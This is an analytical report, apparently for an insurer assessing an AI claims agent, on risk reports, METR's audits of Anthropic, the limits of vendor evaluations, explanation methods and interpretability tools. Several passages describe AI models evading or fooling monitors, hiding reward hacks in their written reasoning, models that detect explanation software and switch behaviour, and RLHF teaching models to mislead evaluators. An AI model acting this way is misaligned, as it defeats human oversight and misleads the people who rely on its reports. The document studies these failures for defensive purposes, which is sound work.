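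Anthropic concludes that this risk is low. It considers three kinds of misalignment and asks, roughly, whether each one exists, how much harm it would do and whether the company would stop it in time.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would Anthropic stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not rated separately | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
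| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Harder to rule out | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the company has thought of enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have deliberately built misalignment into a model.

Most of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose. Suppose someone estimates a 2% chance that a severe, widespread problem exists and a 30% chance that Anthropic would fail to stop it, which gives a combined risk of 0.6%. If the model can hide what it is doing, clean test results no longer do much to justify the 2% estimate, and the monitoring behind the 30% estimate would probably fail too, so both estimates would rise together.

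Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

In the report, "low" describes the risk of catastrophes, so the insurer should not read it as a description of its own risk. An agent could wrongly refuse a thousand burst-pipe claims without affecting the report's conclusions.

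### METR's reviews

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it introduced employee-like access, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. The company could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording and improved an experiment's method, but did not change their conclusions.

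They agreed that the risk was low as of July 15. But 春夏冬 recounts that they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. They also criticized the evidence for Claim 1, because the benchmark Anthropic used to measure covert capabilities left out some ways of evading its monitoring, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Anthropic's monitor had failed in much the same way when it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

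The internal version contained examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitoring had responded to it. After reading them, the reviewers judged that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that the risk of sabotage of safety research was greater. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld and have people test the whole monitoring system by trying to defeat it. A customer who read only the public report could not have known that it was too optimistic.

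METR had more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

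*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what such access can uncover. In its public report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording hid how close the estimate was to two, though it was not false. METR worked from records and interviews without trying out the unreleased models, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

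In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers this a general problem and argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works on evaluations at METR, though the essay gives a personal view. Cotra says evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. This seems right, but the main reason for using evaluators is that they can see what the public can't, and a developer that expected everything to become public would probably show them less.

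### When limited capability is the reason for safety

A developer might argue that its model can't cause a certain harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. This argument holds only as long as the model lacks that ability. Developers are spending billions of dollars to make their models more capable, so the argument will eventually stop holding, though nobody knows exactly when.

METR had made the same kind of argument in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research (METR, 2026). It found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's public record since release suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable of such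 work.

Suppose the insurer's vendor says that the agent can't evade its payment cap by opening a second claim for the same repair, because it loses track of its plan after about twenty steps. The vendor expects that, at the usual pace of progress, its models will be able to do this in twelve months. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as in an earlier period. At that pace, the vendor's models would be able to do it in six months, and an insurer that reviews its vendor once a year could spend half the year relying on an argument that no longer holds.

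People may not notice when the argument stops holding, because tests can stop detecting gains in capability, as Anthropic's best task-based tests did. In a second November publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publication also takes time. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date its conclusion applied to.

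Safety arguments that depend on a safeguard tend to last longer than those that depend on something the model can't do. If the payment software rejects a second claim for the same address and repair, it will keep doing so as the agent gets better at planning, until an agent finds a way around it. The insurer could ask its vendor which safety claims depend on the model lacking an ability, and have the vendor test each new version for that ability.

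### Accurate for the vendor, inaccurate for the buyer

Some years ago, hospitals learned that a vendor's evidence can be a very poor guide to how a model will perform on their own patients. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, offered a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

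*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The score was high enough for an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 (12%) of them. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, about two thirds.

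Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The health news site STAT reported that in 2022 the company overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. From January 2025, a US rule required suppliers of certified medical-records software to give hospitals standard facts about their predictive tools, including the results of any outside validation. By the end of that year, the government had proposed dropping the requirement.

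Another study from Michigan suggests that some of the model's apparent accuracy came from the doctors. Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.53 for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. By the time the model was accurate, doctors had often begun to suspect sepsis, and their tests and treatments were in the data.

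The insurer's vendor could make the same mistake in good faith by testing the agent on closed claim files that contain a human adjuster's notes. The agent would score well partly by reading the adjuster's opinion, which isn't available for a new claim.

Even when an agent's detection rates are the same for the vendor and the insurer, a different mix of cases can change how many of its flags are correct. Suppose the agent flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones in both settings. If the vendor tested it on 20,000 claims, one in ten of them fraudulent, it would flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones, so 64% of its flags would be correct. If only one in a hundred of the insurer's claims is fraudulent, the same number of claims would produce 160 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only 14% would be correct. The vendor's brochure could therefore state both rates accurately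 even though the insurer would flag about six honest claims for every fraudulent one.

So the insurer has to test the agent on its own insurance claims before relying on a vendor's figures. A few hundred recent claims would be enough to detect a gap as large as Michigan's.

### Models that change after the audit

A vendor's or auditor's claim about a model applies only to the version that was examined. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that the newer version had mostly added formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as failure. That is a fair defense of the model's ability, but the change would still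 have broken a customer's software if it ran the code directly.

Developers' own checks can also miss a change for the worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company later said that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

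A contract that fixes the model version helps, but other things can still change the output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and hardware that ran its models, which degraded some answers in August and September 2025. At the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, even though customers were still using the version they had chosen.

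The insurer can check for such changes by running the same 200 old claims through the agent every night, with payments disabled. If an update altered the decision on 2% of claims, or 400 a month, the chance that at least one of the 200 would be decided differently is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, about 98%. The agent may decide some borderline claims differently from night to night even without an update, so the insurer first needs to learn how much variation is normal. This test doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and it will usually miss a change that affects one claim in 10,000.

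### False and hollow assurances

An attestation about a process can be wrong because the process doesn't operate as described. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report and retroactively raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

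SecureBio's trial review, published in July, had agreed with that earlier rating. The reviewers had the unredacted report and answers to many questions, but reading documents is a poor way to discover that a filter isn't running. Someone has to send a forbidden request through each route and see whether the filter blocks it.

Some companies deceive their auditors. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a European quality certificate. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, examined the company's quality system on announced visits, and the company's staff hid the silicone beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such certifiers did not generally have to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Hundreds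 of thousands of women had received the implants, and few could have known that the certifier was not required to test them.

Certifiers can also fail to do the work. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites and told the public that it recertified them every year, but in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal, and the certifier had little reason to turn away paying customers. An AI certificate that is easy to get could attract the wrong vendors in the same way.

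### Independence and the new American auditors

According to 春夏冬, Anthropic's definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone who holds shares in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits this definition poorly. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic says it would prefer the money to come from a pooled or government fund, but neither exists yet.

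Although METR is a nonprofit, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR's October review was critical enough to suggest that friendships had not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it, whereas bank examiners, whom Anthropic cites as its model, are backed by a regulator.

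The US government has begun to press for outside auditors without giving them that kind of backing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and on December 3 they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies also set January dates for board reviews and control standards, with the standards due by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord carries no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026).

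Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor with the necessary skills, let alone agree on what it may see. 春夏冬 observed in October that the industry had no common standard for what evaluators should be able to access or how they should report, which left both to private contracts. One company's auditor might see only outputs, while another works on site and can read the training logs. The claims agent's vendor isn't one of the six companies, so at best these audits will cover the model its product uses. The insurer can still ask which developer's model that is, what the developer let its auditor examine, and who had final approval over what the auditor published.

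## Explanations of individual decisions

Audits and test records describe an agent's work in general, but when the agent refuses a customer's burst-pipe claim, the customer wants to know why. The law often entitles people to a reason for such a refusal. Most American states consider refusing an insurance claim without promptly giving a reasonable explanation an unfair practice. American employers' health plans must give specific reasons for refusing to pay for a treatment.

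### The duty to give reasons

US lending law is stricter about which reasons count. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down must state its specific principal reasons. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, applied this duty to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, so it can't just tick the closest item on a standard form, and it can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated to understand. The CFPB also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and said that lenders must be able to check them.

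The CFPB withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The statute and the regulation stayed in place. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, including the end of liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. None of the three removes the duty to give reasons. Two organizations sued over the changes in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), but lenders must give applicants specific reasons whichever side wins.

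Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems in listed areas, which include credit scoring but not home-insurance claims. In July 2026, the EU delayed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, so they apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, but the right to an explanation depends on that classification, so the right may have little practical effect until the rules apply.

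EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions made entirely by computer. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice applied this rule in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula was not enough, but suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

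Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI Act (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has also adopted rules on when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

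A lender has to report the factors it actually used, whereas an insurer mainly has to show a valid ground in the policy. A claims handler could write a valid refusal letter by citing evidence of a slow leak and the clause that excludes it, without knowing how the AI agent reached its decision. But if the agent had refused the claim because the customer wrote in poor English, the letter would not show that. To find out, the insurer needs an explanation of what the agent did, not just a justification for the outcome.

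### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution assigns each of a model's inputs a share of its output. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose the insurer has a small model that scores how likely a claim is to be invalid, and refuses any claim that scores above 50%. One claim has no photographs, a month-old policy and a high repair quote, and it scores 70%. An ordinary claim, with photographs, an older policy and a typical quote, scores 10%. To divide the 60-point difference among the three unusual facts, the software scores every combination of them.

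| Unusual facts in the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| No photographs | 30% |
| New policy | 20% |
| High quote | 10% |
| No photographs, new policy | 60% |
| No photographs, high quote | 40% |
| New policy, high quote | 20% |
| All three | 70% |

The effect of the missing photographs depends on the other facts. They add 20 points to an otherwise ordinary claim, 40 if the policy is new, 30 if the quote is high, and 50 if both are true. Shapley's formula averages these effects:

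φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of fact *i*, *n* is the number of facts, *v* is the score, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. Three facts have six orders, so the missing photographs contribute (20 + 20 + 40 + 30 + 50 + 50) ÷ 6 = 35 points. The new policy contributes 20 and the high quote 5, so the three contributions add up to the full 60.

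These numbers depend on which claim the insurer treats as ordinary, and common SHAP software averages over many comparison claims instead of using one. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from eight for three facts to more than a billion for thirty, so the software has to estimate. The method suits the claims agent much less well than a small scoring model, because the agent reads thousands of words and several photographs. These contain no obvious list of facts to remove, and deleting words at random produces files unlike any a customer would send.

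A developer can exploit the altered records that explanation software generates. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless factor when they detected these records. The software could then report the harmless factor as the main reason for a decision.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for an altered case *x′* that minimizes

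λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *f* is the model's score, *y′* is the score the person wanted, *d* measures how far the altered case is from the real case *x*, and λ sets how much reaching the wanted score matters. The result is the smallest change that would have been enough.

In the example, photographs would have lowered the score to 20%, and the insurer would have paid. An older policy would have lowered it to 40%, which is also low enough, but the customer can't change the policy's age. A typical quote would have lowered it only to 60%, which is too high. The insurer could truthfully cite either the photographs or the policy's age, so it could choose the one that attracts less scrutiny. If a different surname would also have changed the decision, a letter that mentioned only the photographs would be true but badly misleading.

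An organization can test what affected a decision without understanding the agent that made it, by changing one part of the input and running the agent again. For example, an insurer's agent might refuse a burst-pipe claim that the customer sent without photographs. With payments disabled, the insurer could run the same version of the agent 30 times on the original file and 30 times with photographs added, changing nothing else. If the agent refused the claim 27 times without photographs and twice with them, the missing photographs clearly mattered.

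### Plausible and faithful explanations

The agent can also write its own explanation, which is cheaper and easier to read. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. A customer cannot tell whether a plausible refusal letter is also faithful.

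Researchers usually test whether a model's explanations are faithful by planting a cue that changes its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions the cue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested two cues. In one test, the correct answer to every example question was "A", and in the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. Both cues drew models toward wrong answers, and the user's suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from about 60% to 23%. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the cue.

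Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a trick earned full marks. The models used the trick on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

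Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects only unfaithfulness that produces contradictions, which may be why Claude's rate is so much lower here than in tests with hints.

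A model's written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty concealing what they were doing on tasks that required them to work through the steps in writing. The agent's written calculation of a roof's depreciation is therefore probably better evidence of how it reached its conclusion than its stated reason for finding a photograph suspicious, which it may have judged without working through any steps.

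### Does an explanation predict behavior?

A correct explanation of what caused a decision should help someone predict what would change it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a large test around this idea in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behavior, edited the prompt in ways that might affect it, and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

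In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short programming function and misstated the range of numbers it could return in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 responses. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the inputs did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. The model apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic, even though its step-by-step working was correct.

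Karvonen and colleagues then gave other models the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8, working from the conversation alone, had an AUC of 0.81 when predicting Gemma's behavior, where 0.5 would be chance.

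For two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, the researchers also gave the predictors the model's own explanation of its behavior, but this did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the two models on explanations from the investigations, the models' new explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

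A model may have no special insight into its own behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own behavior and trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. If this holds for larger models, the claims agent's account of its own refusal deserves about as much weight as a guess from another model trained on its past decisions. Researchers disagree about whether models have special insight into themselves, and an earlier experiment with the same two models found some self-knowledge on narrower questions.

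The investigators chose the test behavior because it was odd, so it may be harder to explain than ordinary decisions. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models' explanations did help predict their decisions when the inputs were simple tables of facts. A claim file includes a form with fixed fields, which is similar to such a table, but also letters, quotes and photographs.

A model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its decision, even when it reasons before answering. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time and reasoned that it had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. An AI claims agent could similarly cite a suspicious quote as its reason for refusing a claim when the refusal depended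 on the order of the documents.

The insurer could run the same kind of investigation on refused claims. A thorough investigation of one claim takes 10 to 15 edits with 30 responses each, or 300 to 450 runs of the agent. Investigating all 2,000 monthly refusals this way would take 600,000 to 900,000 runs, at least 30 times the agent's normal workload. A lighter version, with five to eight edits and ten responses each, would take 5,000 to 8,000 runs for 100 contested refusals, which might be feasible. This version would also detect causes that a handler would never guess from the file.

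### Should high-stakes decisions use simpler models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would object to the insurer explaining an opaque model at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that after-the-fact explanations must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the model itself, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to read.

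Rudin argues that using a model people can understand usually doesn't reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Defendants can check whether their prior offenses were counted correctly under these rules, but they can't check how COMPAS calculated its estimate because the formula is secret.

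The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Scherer, London compares opaque AI with drugs, and he adds that doctors' theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong. He argues that rejecting a more accurate system because nobody can explain it would harm patients. He would require careful validation and restrict each system to the tasks and populations for which its accuracy is known.

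Neither position transfers easily to an agent that handles open-ended work. The insurer can't follow Rudin's advice for the whole job, because reading a plumber's letter or judging a photograph of a damaged roof can't be reduced to a short list of rules. London's approach requires a defined task and a way to recognize correct answers. The insurer can measure how often handlers agree with the agent's burst-pipe decisions, but an assistant that does whatever staff ask has no single accuracy rate to validate.

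The insurer could apply Rudin's recommendation to part of the work. The agent would read the file and fill in a form with the date of the damage, its cause and the documents supplied, and a readable set of rules would then determine the outcome of the claim. Anyone could see which entry had led to a refusal and compare it with the documents. How the agent arrived at an entry such as "gradual wear" would remain opaque, but the customer would know which entry to dispute.

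An accuracy figure doesn't give a customer the reason for a refusal. If 95% of the agent's 2,000 monthly refusals are correct, it wrongly refuses 100 customers a month, but the figure doesn't show which ones. A customer who learns that the insurer blamed an old leak can send the invoice for a pipe replaced in March. The CFPB's withdrawn circular listed correcting such mistakes as one purpose of the lending rule.

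The choice between the two designs depends partly on how many wrongful refusals customers get reversed. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 refusals, the agent alone makes 20 mistakes and the form with rules makes 30. If customers get 20% of the agent's mistakes reversed, 16 remain. If clearer reasons help them get 60% of the other system's mistakes reversed, 12 remain. In this example, the less accurate system leaves fewer people wrongly refused as long as customers get more than about 47% of its mistakes reversed. Rudin and London don't supply the actual reversal rate, but the insurer could estimate it with a trial. The rate would probably be lower for customers who are ill, busy or afraid of official letters.

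### Persuasive reasons and reasons nobody can check

Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, but did not make them more accurate than seeing only the AI's confidence.

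Training can make this worse without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that models trained to produce answers that people approved of became more convincing but no better at the tasks. Evaluators with three to ten minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often after this training, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The insurer's handlers have ten minutes per file. If the vendor trains its agent on how often handlers approve its refusals, the agent may learn to write more convincing arguments for the same bad decisions.

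More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. If an agent can value a damaged roof without writing out intermediate steps, the handlers lose the kind of reasoning that is hardest to fake. Behavior with one concrete cause may also become rarer. From the same 4,714 prompts, Karvonen and colleagues obtained 1,497 usable test questions for Qwen3-8B but 1,076 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, because more capable models showed such behavior less often.

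Even a faithful explanation may be useless to its reader. Suppose the agent correctly identifies a fraud ring from faint similarities among 400 photographs, none of which would look suspicious alone. It could list every similarity and the weight it gave each, but neither the handler nor an honest customer who happened to match the pattern could judge whether the conclusion followed. A shorter explanation might be readable only because it omitted most of the actual reason.

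The insurer could require each refusal to be based on a policy clause and evidence that a handler can confirm without relying on the agent. If 40 refusals a month failed that test and the average claim was $1,500, paying those claims would cost $60,000 a month and might encourage more fraud. Sending them to human investigators would cost less if the investigators could find evidence in most of the fraudulent ones. The investigators would treat the agent's suspicion as a tip, and the customer would receive a reason they could dispute.

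## Tools that read a model's internal workings

If the insurer's agent refuses a claim partly because the customer wrote in poor English, its letter and written reasoning might not mention this. But anything that affects the decision must pass through the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Interpretability tools use these activations, or the model's parameters, to work out what the model represents or computes.

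### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that tests whether activations contain one particular piece of information. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its agent registers that a customer isn't a native English speaker. It would collect 1,000 customer letters, half of them from non-native speakers, run them through the model, and save an activation *h* from each. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, the probe learns 5,000 weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*. It then computes

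probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w·h* means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the probe can correctly sort letters it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information.

Probes need so little computation that a company could run one on every claim. They can also pick up things that tests of behavior miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, cites 2024 work in which researchers used a model's activations to detect deceptive behavior that others had deliberately trained into it. The survey describes probes as efficient and relatively robust, but coarse.

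A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and the information it finds may not have affected the decision. A model might register a customer's first language only because doing so helps it predict the next word. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking correlation for causation as the main pitfall of probes and recommends following up with an intervention. An engineer could remove the probe's direction, *w*, from the activations while the agent works on the claim, then see whether the agent still refuses.

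### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into concepts that no one has to name in advance. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, recalls that most neurons in language models turned out to be "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

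The autoencoder learns a large set of directions, *d*, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *f* is zero or positive and gives the strength of one feature. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalizes active features, so most strengths end up at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers, or increasingly AI models, then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. One feature Anthropic found seemed to stand for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". It might be active when a customer is vague about the date of a leak.

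Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the company had found about 3% of them. Anthropic also showed that some features affect behavior. When it amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Feature labels can be misleading. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may stay inactive in some cases its label covers. A feature labeled "water damage", for example, might not respond to burst pipes. Barez and colleagues add that a sensible label doesn't show that the model uses the feature, and that an autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately without capturing how the model computes with them.

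### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, published it in May. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

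L = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where *AV(h)* is the verbalizer's description and *AR* turns it back into numbers. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

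FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores rose.

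The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but even those successes are hard to explain if the description was unrelated to the model's plan.

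### Checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release

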